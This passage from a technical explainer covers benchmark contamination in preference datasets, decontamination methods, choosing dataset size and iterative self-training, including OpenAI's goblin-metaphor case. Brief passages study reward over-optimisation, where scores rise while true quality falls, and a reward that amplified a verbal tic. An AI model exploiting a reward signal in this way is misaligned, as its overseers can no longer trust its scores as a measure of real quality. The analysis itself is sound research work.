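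A generator that writes prompts can reproduce test questions from memory. Before asking it for prompts, a team can check for this by giving it the first 60% of each test question and seeing whether it can complete the rest. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with unreliable graders, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the questions in MATH-500 this way, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

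Benchmark makers can also copy questions from a popular training set. Any model or dataset that used that training set will then overlap with the benchmark.

### The RewardBench case

RewardBench tests reward models on 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a better response and a worse one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model in *Skywork-Reward* on about 80,000 preference pairs, a forerunner of SynPref-40M, and it held first place on the RewardBench leaderboard in 2024. While they were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of their training prompts might overlap with the test.

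The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a fully synthetic dataset. In the Magpie method, a chat model, in this case Llama 3.1 405B, receives only the marker that opens a user's turn and writes the user's message. The RewardBench team suspected that Meta had trained the model on the overlapping prompts. RewardBench had borrowed questions from older tests, some of which contain prompts derived from Alpaca, a widely used training set. The exact cause of the overlap remains unclear.

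Liu and colleagues then checked their own data and two other preference datasets with the RewardBench team's matching script, which looks for shared n-grams of 7 to 13 words.

| Dataset | Contaminated training prompts | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork-Reward, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork-Reward, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

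Djuhera and colleagues built UltraMix using FsfairX, a reward model trained on Preference 700K. Liu and colleagues cleaned their own data by removing the pairs in Magpie Ultra that matched RewardBench prompts, but they left the scattered matches in other sources. This reduced the number of contaminated training prompts by 92%, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell by only a third.

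When the reward models were retrained on the cleaned data, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference.

If the copied prompts had inflated the original RewardBench scores, cleaning should have lowered them. In the later paper on SynPref-40M, Liu and colleagues also tested the same four models on RewardBench 2, which uses newly written prompts. Cleaning lowered these scores slightly, from 73.1 to 71.8 for the 8B model and from 75.8 to 75.3 for the 27B model. Inflation on the old test would produce the opposite pattern. All of these changes are small, though. A score of 93% on 2,985 items has a standard error of about half a point, so cleaning may have had no real effect on RewardBench.

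Liu and colleagues suspect that the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with those in RewardBench. A simpler explanation is that the pairs shared prompts with RewardBench but not responses. RewardBench tests whether a model can identify the better of two particular responses, and a training pair with different responses to the same prompt doesn't contain that answer.

### The TruthfulQA case

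UltraFeedback's prompts include 811 questions from TruthfulQA. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained a 13B model with DPO on the prompts from each source separately to find out which parts of UltraFeedback were useful. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of the training prompts | Prompts | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|---|
| None (student after SFT) | – | 56.6 |
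| TruthfulQA | 811 | 55.7 |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | 60.8 |
| FLAN | 20,939 | 62.4 |
| Full training set | 60,908 | 69.3 |

Training on TruthfulQA's own 811 questions did not raise the TruthfulQA score, while training on any of the other sources did. The full training set, which did not include those questions, raised it by 12.7 points. Ivison and colleagues note that they used Argilla's version of UltraFeedback, which had the TruthfulQA prompts removed. Consistent with this, the separate sources add up to 63,966 prompts, one fewer than in the original UltraFeedback, so the 811 questions must have come from the original release.

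The TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback did not cause the gain, though a team that found them there could easily have concluded that they did. The result also makes it less likely that these questions explain UltraMix's advantage on TruthfulQA, but doesn't rule this out, because 811 pairs may be too few to have much effect on their own.

Supervised fine-tuning on leaked questions can have a very large effect. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions mixed with benchmark items that were each repeated three times. They compared it with a model trained on the general instructions alone.

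| What leaked into training | TruthfulQA, clean model | TruthfulQA, contaminated model | MMLU, clean model | MMLU, contaminated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of the test items | 28.7% | 97.6% | 45.1% | 89.2% |
| Paraphrases of the test items | 24.9% | 97.1% | 43.4% | 87.5% |
| Other items from the same benchmark | 26.9% | 86.1% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

The difference probably arises because fine-tuning on a benchmark item teaches the model the benchmark's answer. In UltraFeedback, models wrote the responses, and the chosen response may not resemble the official answer.

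### Measuring overlap and inflation separately

Overlap is the amount of test text that appears in the training data. Inflation is the difference in score between a student trained on the overlapping data and one trained without it. Overlap doesn't reliably predict inflation. Hundreds of RewardBench prompts matched training data without any visible benefit, while in Chai and colleagues' experiment, paraphrases that a matching filter could miss added more than 40 points.

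Overlap does set a ceiling on what copied questions can contribute. If a share *s* of the test has leaked, and the student would have answered a share *a* of those questions correctly anyway, the copies can add at most

$$s\,(1-a)$$

If 18% of a test's questions leaked and the student already gets 40% of those right, the copies can raise its score by at most about 11 points. Tülu 3 counted a dataset as contaminated only if it overlapped with more than 2% of a benchmark, and a 2% overlap can add at most 2 points. These limits don't apply to related questions that aren't copies, which raised TruthfulQA by 59 points in the table above.

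A team can measure inflation directly by training one student on the full dataset and another on a version in which random clean pairs replace the matching ones. A method that takes less compute is to train one student and compare how much it improves on test questions with and without a match in the dataset. *DataComp-LM* (2024) made a similar comparison for pretraining data, and on most benchmarks the model scored about the same on the full test as on the clean part. Neither method detects preference leakage, in which a related judge inflates the score without any copied text.

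### Matching n-grams step by step

Ettinger and colleagues used the same matching settings for all of Olmo 3's post-training data, including the prompts of the preference set. The procedure works as follows:

1. Collect the questions from every benchmark on which the team will report results, and standardise details such as capital letters.
2. Split each test question into 8-grams and store them in an index.
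3. Look up the 8-grams of each training prompt in the index, and count how many of a test question's 8-grams appear in that prompt.
4. Ignore matches that mean nothing. Ettinger and colleagues excluded stock phrases, which they identified for each benchmark by reading the matches, and n-grams made up mostly of one-character tokens, which are usually mathematical symbols.
5. Remove the training example if it matches at least half of a test question's 8-grams.

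*MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open pretraining dataset, also deletes from its index every n-gram that occurs in a benchmark's training split. Many benchmarks come with a training split that anyone may use, and without this step, legitimate use of that split could look like a leak of the test.

An invented test question shows how this works: "Maria has 48 marbles and gives her brother twelve of them. Later she buys another thirty. How many marbles does she have by Sunday of that week?" Its 27 words form 27 − 8 + 1 = 20 8-grams, so Olmo 3's rule flags a training prompt that matches 10 or more of them. The table shows how many matches remain when the training prompt is worded slightly differently but the answer is still 66.

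| Changes in the training prompt | Matching 8-grams (of 20) | Words covered by a matching 8-gram (of 27) | Matching 13-grams (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 27 | 15 |
| "12" for "twelve" | 12 | 26 | 6 |
| "12" for "twelve", "30" for "thirty" | 5 | 19 | 0 |
| "sister" for "brother", "30" for "thirty", "Friday" for "Sunday" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule flags the prompt at | 10 (Olmo 3) | 14 (Tülu 3) | 1 (SynPref-40M) |

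Changing one word alters up to eight 8-grams, so writing two numbers as digits is enough to evade Olmo 3's rule. Changing every eighth word, as in the last version, leaves no 8-gram intact.

The Tülu 3 rule is more robust because it counts the words (strictly, tokens) covered by matching 8-grams and flags a prompt when these make up more than half of the test question. It still catches the version with two changes. Ettinger and colleagues used the Tülu 3 toolkit, so Olmo 3's filter may also count words, even though their report describes a share of n-grams. A team that copies these settings should check the code.

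Short questions need separate treatment. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) notes that 8-grams are impractical for test items with fewer than eight words. For example, "Where did fortune cookies originate?" has only five words, so a team would have to look for exact matches or use shorter n-grams.

### Stricter and looser filters

For SynPref-40M, Liu and colleagues removed every pair that shared a 13-gram with the first prompt of a benchmark conversation. They read the flagged examples and found that about 23% were false positives. They then searched again with n-grams of 5 to 13 words and had a large Qwen3 model judge the results, and none of the new matches was real contamination.

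*Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (2024) describes an even stricter rule for UltraInteract, a set of 220,000 preference pairs. For most of its tasks, the rule removed any instruction that shared an 8-gram with a test question. This would catch the marble question with two changes but not with three.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, uses a weighted score instead of a simple count. Its filter finds shared runs of eight tokens, extends each match as far as possible, and gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. Short test items have to match more closely than long ones. The developers removed every document that scored at least 0.85, a total of 88,625 in the datasets they had finished cleaning. Most matches were nearly exact copies, and 85% involved MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

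These settings may not suit preference data. The filter splits each test item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, and it gives a document that copies only the question a lower score than one that copies everything. Prompts in a preference dataset often contain only the question, so a team using the filter on this data may need a lower threshold.

The K2-Horizon developers also scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. That is reasonable for their own evaluation, but anyone who tests the models on another benchmark has to check for contamination again. The same applies to a team that reuses a "decontaminated" preference dataset with different tests.

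A filter that is too strict can discard a lot of useful data. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another family of open models, decontamination removed 60,367 of 346,751 examples from one multilingual dataset. Most were false positives, which the developers describe as common for multilingual data.

Creative and other open-ended prompts also share many standard phrases. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore removed a training prompt only if it was identical to a benchmark prompt, or if the two shared both enough n-grams and a specific detail, such as a title, a name or a long source text. This removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts. With any rule, a team can read 100 of the flagged examples to check whether it is deleting test questions or prompts that merely share stock phrases with them.

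### Finding paraphrases and translations

The K2-Horizon developers say their filter will not find paraphrased or translated test questions. This is a serious gap because paraphrases inflated scores so much in Chai and colleagues' experiment.

*MeditronFO* (2026), on medical language models, describes a partial solution. Its filter flags any training example that shares an 8-gram with a test question, then aligns the two texts token by token and removes the example if no more than half of the text differs. This catches light rewording, including the marble question with two changes, but it would miss the last version, which shares no 8-gram with the test question.

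Soft matching can find a benchmark question even when some words have been inserted, deleted or replaced with similar ones. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool for very large text collections, found a web page with nearly the same sentence as an MMLU question about direct and alternating current, completed with the answer. But it also flagged a page that only discussed the same causes of food poisoning as another question.

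Comparing embeddings can also match texts that have no words in common. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, describes checking first for exact copies, then for matching 8-grams, and finally with an embedding search. The Tülu 3 team also tried embeddings but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic.

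For each test question, the team can use embeddings to retrieve the five most similar training prompts, then ask a judge model whether each one is the same question in other words. With 10,000 test questions, this takes 50,000 short judge calls, a quarter of the number needed to label 200,000 pairs. For prompts in other languages, the team can use multilingual embeddings or translate the prompts before the search. Translating back rarely restores the original wording, so n-gram matching alone won't be enough.

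### Checking the responses as well

The Tülu 3 team checked only the prompts for benchmark questions, because teams often replace the responses in a dataset with new ones. That makes sense for a collection of prompts, but a finished preference dataset also contains the responses the student will train on. If a prompt asks for ten algebra practice problems, the chosen response may contain ten benchmark questions with solutions, which a check of the prompts would miss.

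The risk depends on what the generators have memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that Qwen3-8B was trained on benchmark questions, because its scores rose sharply even when reinforcement learning rewarded incorrect answers. The evidence is indirect. It matters because models from the same family wrote the responses for Olmo 3's preference set, and Ettinger and colleagues describe decontaminating only that set's prompts.

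The second search by Liu and colleagues is a better example to follow because it covered the prompt and both responses. The rejected response matters too, because DPO usually lowers its probability. A correct test solution there could therefore reduce the student's score instead of inflating it.

It helps to record where each match occurs. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) reports matches with the test question and the reference answer separately, and treats overlap as likely only when both are present. In a preference dataset, pairs with the test question in the prompt and the reference answer in the chosen response should be removed first.

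### Using fresh and altered tests

Cleaning the preference data can't remove what the student learned in pretraining. *Checking the Checkers* discusses an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, a newer test, the gains from random rewards largely vanished.

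A student model may score higher on an old benchmark after training because it has memorised the questions, or because training strengthened its existing habit of reasoning in computer code. Researchers still disagree about which explanation is right. In either case, the improvement doesn't prove that the training data taught the model anything.

The safest tests are therefore newer than the training data of both the student and the generators. Tests don't stay new enough for long. AIME 2025, for example, is already too old for models trained in 2026. New tests can also differ in difficulty from older ones. Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, but the new tasks are harder, so the drop doesn't measure contamination.

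Altering an existing test avoids some of these problems. If Maria starts with 50 marbles instead of 48, the correct answer becomes 68, and a student that has memorised the original will still answer 66. Chai and colleagues point out that rewriting can change a question's difficulty, so the team should test the student on both versions before and after preference training. If the score rises from 60% to 70% on the original questions but only from 57% to 61% on the altered ones, about 6 of the 10 points gained depend on the original questions and probably don't reflect better mathematical ability.

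## Deciding how many pairs to train on

A clean dataset still leaves open how much of it to use. More pairs cost more to produce, and past some point they can make the student worse. A dataset can also grow in three ways, which don't work equally well. Suppose a team starts with 50,000 prompts and one pair for each:

| What grows | Prompts | Responses | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
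| Prompts | 200,000 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Pairs per prompt (four of the six that four responses allow) | 50,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Samples per prompt (eight, from which the team keeps one pair) | 50,000 | 400,000 | 50,000 |

### What the 200,000th pair adds

On its own, the 200,000th pair adds very little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the benefit of preference data grows with the number of pairs *M*. They treated the scores of a 70B reward model as the truth and had it label up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained small reward models on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, used each one to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and checked the picks against the 70B model's scores. The largest gain that each small model achieved closely followed

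$$\text{gain} \approx a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

On this curve, the 200,000th pair adds about 1/23 as much as the 10,000th. The gain from each doubling falls more slowly. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 pairs adds 94% as much as going from 25,000 to 50,000, but takes four times as many new pairs.

The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because a plain logarithm fitted the smallest model's results almost as well. The experiment used 300 pairs per prompt, so 200,000 pairs covered only 667 prompts, and a dataset with one pair per prompt may follow a different curve. The experiment also did not train any student with DPO.

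The theory behind the formula also says how far training should move the student:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread in quality among responses, *p* is the chance that a given response suits a given prompt, and *K* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from their starting point. If *K* is the smaller term, the student could still gain by moving further. If the logarithm is smaller, the data can't support further movement, and more training risks over-optimisation, in which the student's scores keep rising while its true quality falls. Doubling the data raises the logarithm by only about 0.7.

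### New prompts or more pairs for old ones

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) compared two of the three ways of growing a dataset. Adding pairs with new prompts noticeably improved the student on several benchmarks. Forming more pairs from UltraFeedback's four responses per prompt, which grew the dataset from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000, hardly changed the average score. Scores on DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K and AlpacaEval fell slightly.

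Four responses form six pairs, but the gaps between their scores are not independent. If A beats B by 1 point and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 3. Three gaps determine the other three, so half of the pairs repeat what the rest imply, at least when one judge has scored all four responses. The extra pairs also contain no new text.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) covers a parallel case at a very small scale, the task of completing sonnets. Training on 65 pairs raised the score for overlap with the real poem by 0.28 points over SFT, but training on 325 pairs from 65 prompts gave no gain.

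*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives some theoretical support for preferring new prompts to more responses per prompt. It analyses how to divide a fixed sampling budget in reinforcement learning, and strongly favours new prompts when every response takes the same compute. If reading a prompt takes a lot of compute compared with writing a response, it is better to sample more responses from each prompt, but their number should grow only as the 2/3 power of the ratio between the two. A prompt that takes eight times as much compute to read justifies four times as many responses.

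New prompts don't always help, though. Lambert and colleagues found that prompts the student had not seen in SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, but the average score fell from 62.3 to 61.6 when they added unseen WildChat prompts to one of their best mixes for the 8B model. They left the 82,783 pairs built from these prompts out of the final 8B set, which has 271,409 pairs, but included them in the 70B set, which has 334,302. The 0.7-point drop may be noise, but it gives no reason to add more prompts of that kind. Before counting new prompts as an increase in dataset size, a team should use the diversity measures described earlier to check whether they add topics.

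In a test on UltraFeedback with otherwise identical settings, one pass over the pairs raised the student's average from 55.7 to 57.3, while three passes over the same pairs lowered it to 53.4.

### Where Olmo 3's scores stopped improving

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues treated dataset size as a setting to tune, like the learning rate. They trained the student on increasing numbers of strong-and-weak pairs and found that the best number depended on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval (general chat) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data didn't help or lowered them. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the student was still improving when the other two scores began to drop. Early experiments with judged pairs showed similar trends.

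The final sets, 200,000 pairs for Think and about 260,000 for Instruct, are therefore a compromise. Both are much larger than the size at which chat performance stopped improving in that experiment, although the final mixes also contain different prompts.

A peak doesn't have to mean that the additional pairs are bad. In the small mathematical model of delta learning, every update moves the student in the same direction, which contains a little of the truth and a lot of the teachers' errors. Take the earlier example, in which the teachers' cosines with the truth are 0.3 and 0.1, the student's is 0.8, and all their errors are unrelated. After the student has moved *t* times the vector *v*, its cosine is

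$$\frac{0.8+0.2t}{\sqrt{(0.8+0.2t)^2+0.36+1.9t^2}}$$

This value rises from 0.800 to 0.802 at *t* = 0.05, returns to 0.800 at about *t* = 0.1 and falls to 0.786 at *t* = 0.2. At first the progress towards the truth outweighs the errors, but the error term grows with the square of *t*. The peak occurs even with unlimited data, so the remedy is to stop early.

This makes a size sweep harder to interpret. With 128 pairs per update, one pass over 100,000 pairs takes 781 updates, and one pass over 200,000 takes 1,563. If the second student is worse, the cause could be the extra data or the extra updates. Ettinger and colleagues describe their sweep as controlling the total amount of optimisation, and varied the learning rate along with the size.

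### More samples per prompt

The third way of growing a dataset is to sample more responses to each prompt while keeping the number of pairs the same, so that each pair is chosen from a larger pool. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer each UltraFeedback prompt up to 200 times, and one of the models up to 400 times. A reward model scored the responses. The usual rule chooses the highest-scoring response and rejects the lowest-scoring one.

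The table shows Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. The last column shows results from using a response that scores about two standard deviations below the prompt's average (μ − 2σ) in place of the lowest-scoring one.

| Samples per prompt | Lowest score rejected | Score near μ − 2σ rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% | – |
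| 20 | 46.9% | – |
| 60 | 43.0% | – |
| 200 | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| 400 | 42.0% | 49.1% |

With the usual rule, using 80 times as many samples made the student 3 points worse. Changing only the rejected response turned this loss into a gain of 4 points.

The exact quality of the rejected response matters less than keeping it clearly worse than the chosen one. With 400 samples, rejecting a response one standard deviation below average gave 48.3%, and rejecting an average one gave 48.2%. Rejecting a response two standard deviations above average gave only 28.4%, because the chosen and rejected responses were almost equally good.

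Xiao and colleagues recommend rejecting the worst of five random samples and choosing the best of all the samples. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, two standard deviations below the mean, but for a normal distribution it falls on average only 1.16 standard deviations below. The rule probably works because any rejected sample from average to moderately bad will do. All four models trained this way improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200, except that one dropped slightly at the end.

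The most likely reason for the decline is that extreme scores tend to come from unusual cases, including the reward model's worst mistakes. Suppose the reward model badly underrates 1% of responses, for example because they use an uncommon format. With five samples per prompt, the chance of including at least one such response is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 5%, but with 400 samples it is 98%. At 400 samples, the rejected response is therefore nearly always one of these mistakes, and the student learns to avoid something harmless. This explanation requires the errors to be rare and large. If they followed a bell curve, the real difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses would keep growing with the number of samples, even though part of the measured gap was error.

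Xiao and colleagues argue instead that a very large gap in reward saturates the loss, so that the student overfits to outliers. But the DPO loss uses only the label and the student's own probabilities, so the argument works only if those probabilities follow the rewards. Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one did give the lowest training loss, which suggests that the student could tell them apart too easily. The lowest-scoring response might also break off or repeat itself, in which case the student learns to avoid something it almost never writes. Nobody has read enough of these responses to say which explanation is right.

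Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several responses is still common. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using this rule with extra conditions. For general prompts, the best response must score above 6 out of 10 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, and neither response may be more than 1.5 times as long as the other. These conditions remove near-ties and large length differences, but they don't catch a good response that was wrongly given a low score.

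Sampling 400 responses for each of 200,000 prompts would produce 80 million responses. That expense is hard to justify for the 4 points gained over five samples per prompt, and most teams would do better to spend the money on prompts.

### Pairs that are too hard for the student

If extra pairs can do harm, a team may want to leave some out. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that the pairs to drop are those too difficult for the student. Their method, Selective DPO, has three steps:

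1. Split the dataset in half at random and train a model with DPO on each half. Do this three times, which gives six models.
2. Measure each pair's loss under the three models that did not train on it, and take the average. A high loss marks the pair as difficult.
3. Train the student on the easiest part of the data, from easy to hard.

Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral 7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama 3 8B. The order of the pairs made little difference, so the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. On a smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to train on rose from 64% for a 3B student to 81% for a 14B one, which fits the idea that bigger models can learn from harder pairs.

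Gao and colleagues also tested whether the hard pairs were just mislabelled. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't help, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. That doesn't follow, because if half of those labels were wrong, or the responses were effectively tied, reversing them all would leave just as many wrong. Removing such pairs would still help, as it did in Yeh and Li's comparison of cleaning methods. A high loss under models trained on other pairs is a kind of disagreement with the label, so Selective DPO may partly be a label filter, like the one that made UltraMix smaller and better than its largest source.

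The gains have not held up well. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reran the method with a newer judge, GPT-4.1.

| Student | DPO, corrected for length | Selective DPO, corrected for length | DPO, uncorrected | Selective DPO, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 8.9% | 16.8% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.1% | 3.9% | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.4% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
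| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 19.5% | 3.3% | 20.3% | 1.1% |

For Llama 3 8B, the large gain disappears after the correction, so it probably came from longer answers. Gao and colleagues list the tendency to produce longer responses as a limitation. Poor settings may have caused the Instruct model's collapse, but it shows that the team needs to test the method on its own student.

Pang and colleagues agree that hard pairs, which they define as those with a small gap between the judge's scores, harm DPO. Students trained on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs did worse as the gaps got smaller. Instead of discarding the 7,387 hardest pairs, they ran DPO on the rest and then SFT on the hard pairs' chosen responses. This raised Llama 3 8B's corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 9.4% to 14.4% but lowered its Arena-Hard score from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method is a poor default because it is so sensitive to its threshold: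 treating more pairs as hard reduced the AlpacaEval win rate to 6.5% and then 3.8%, below ordinary DPO.

Another option is to select pairs before paying for labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many responses per prompt and labelling only the most informative comparisons. The evidence for this kind of selection is not encouraging so far. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared active with random selection over repeated DPO runs and concluded that random selection is hard to beat. Any selection method therefore has to outperform a random subset of the same size.

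### Testing four sizes

A team that already has 200,000 pairs can measure how many to use:

1. Shuffle the prompts within each category, keeping all pairs from one prompt together. Take the first eighth, quarter and half of each category, which gives subsets of about 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pairs. Each subset contains the smaller ones, and the proportions of chat, mathematics and so on stay the same.
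2. Train a separate student on each subset and on the full set, for one pass, from the same SFT model. Saving checkpoints from a single long run is no substitute, because the learning rate will not have finished falling at the earlier ones.
3. Try about three learning rates at each size.
4. Repeat one size with several random seeds to see how much scores vary by chance.
5. Plot held-out scores for each domain against size, with each doubling the same distance apart.

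The four runs together use 375,000 pairs and cost less than twice as much as the full run alone. Lambert and colleagues trained their 8B model on 271,409 pairs in 10 hours on eight H100 processors. At that speed, and at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, the four runs would cost about $220, or $660 if each were repeated at three learning rates. Training on long reasoning responses would cost far more.

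Here is an invented result, in which differences between scores have a standard error of 1 point:

| Domain | 25,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40.0 | 43.1 | 45.2 | 44.0 |
| Mathematics | 61.0 | 63.2 | 65.1 | 67.0 |
| Instruction-following | 78.5 | 79.0 | 79.1 | 76.8 |
| Average | 59.8 | 61.8 | 63.1 | 62.6 |

Chat scores stop improving at about 100,000 pairs, and their later drop could be due to chance. Mathematics scores are still improving at 200,000. Instruction-following scores gain almost nothing after 25,000 pairs and then fall by more than two standard errors. The average score is highest at 100,000 pairs, but the team might do better with all the mathematics pairs and half of the others. It would have to train on that mix to find out, because pairs from one domain can affect scores in another.

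Small tests can hide these patterns. A single score of 70% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about 2 points, as large as most of the gains in the table.

The plot can't separate the effects of more data and more training. To separate them, the team can train another student for two passes over 100,000 pairs and compare it with the one trained for a single pass over 200,000. If both do worse than a student trained for a single pass over 100,000, the student is probably training for too long. If only the two-pass student does worse, the new pairs are worth having.

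The curve also applies only to one student and one mix of data. A larger student may benefit from pairs that a smaller one can't use, and 50,000 prompts on missing topics might still help even if the curve is flat. The plot won't reveal faults that the held-out tests don't measure. Olmo 3's tendency to abandon correct answers, for example, took at least 75,000 pairs to appear in full, so a trial at 25,000 could look safer than the final model. Response length, diversity and any known unwanted behavior need their own lines on the plot.

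The best of twelve runs (four dataset sizes, each at three learning rates) will look slightly better than it is, because the top score is partly luck. Lambert and colleagues kept a second set of benchmarks that they did not look at during development, and a team needs something similar to get a fair score for the size it chooses.

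## Reusing a model's own outputs over several rounds

The student has so far trained once, on a finished dataset. Teams can also train in rounds:

1. The current model answers each prompt several times.
2. A judge ranks the answers.
3. The winners train the next model, which then writes the answers for the next round.

Each round applies the judge's preferences to outputs that the same preferences have already shaped, so a slight bias can build up.

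### How a small preference compounds

Suppose that a share *p* of a model's outputs has some habit, such as a favourite metaphor, and that these outputs win 60% of comparisons with outputs that lack it. The team samples two outputs and keeps the better one. With probability p², both have the habit, so the winner does too. With probability 2p(1 − p), only one has it, and that one wins 60% of the time. If the next model copies the winners exactly, its share is

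$$p' = p^2 + 0.6 \times 2p(1-p) = p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

| Round | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with the habit | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% | 5.9% | 29% | 75% |

No single round looks alarming. The team would need about 22,000 outputs from each of the two models to detect the first increase at two standard errors.

The habit grows faster when the judge picks from more samples. While it is rare, it grows by a factor of 1.2 per round with two samples, 1.33 with four, and nearly 1.5 with very many. At the upper limit, it rises from 1% to 37% in ten rounds.

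### How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why the company's models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. This is the best-documented case of a model's habit growing.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but neither rise seemed especially worrying.

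The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from the "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose and whose system prompt asked for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT.

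The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give the creature outputs higher scores, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. (This is a share of datasets, not of comparisons, so it can't replace the 60% in the formula above.)

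The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. This would happen if training raised the log-probability of these words by a similar amount in all contexts, because that multiplies all small rates by about the same factor.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs contain a verbal tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and training on those outputs as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data strengthens it further. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tic words, but most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

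OpenAI mentions preference data only as another place where such outputs might be reused, and doesn't report finding the words there. It also doesn't report retraining a model without the affected SFT examples, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from reused outputs and how much came directly from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, and users noticed it soon after the release. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the instruction began "Never talk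 about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals" and made an exception for clearly relevant mentions.

### Retraining without selection

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about training on model outputs, but it concerns a different process, in which nobody selects which outputs to train on. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process across generations of models. The models first lose rare content, and later their outputs converge on a narrow range that hardly resembles the original data.

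Ideas disappear over several rounds mainly because each training set is a finite sample. Suppose each generation trains on 200,000 outputs of the previous one, and a certain idea appears in one output in 200,000 on average. The chance that it is missing from the next training set is (1 − 1/200,000)^200,000, or about 37%. Once it is missing, a model that reproduces its training data exactly can never bring it back. Shumailov and colleagues prove that such a chain eventually produces the same output every time, if each generation trains only on the previous one's outputs and none of the original data. In practice, models also add errors because they can't represent the data perfectly or training doesn't find the best fit.

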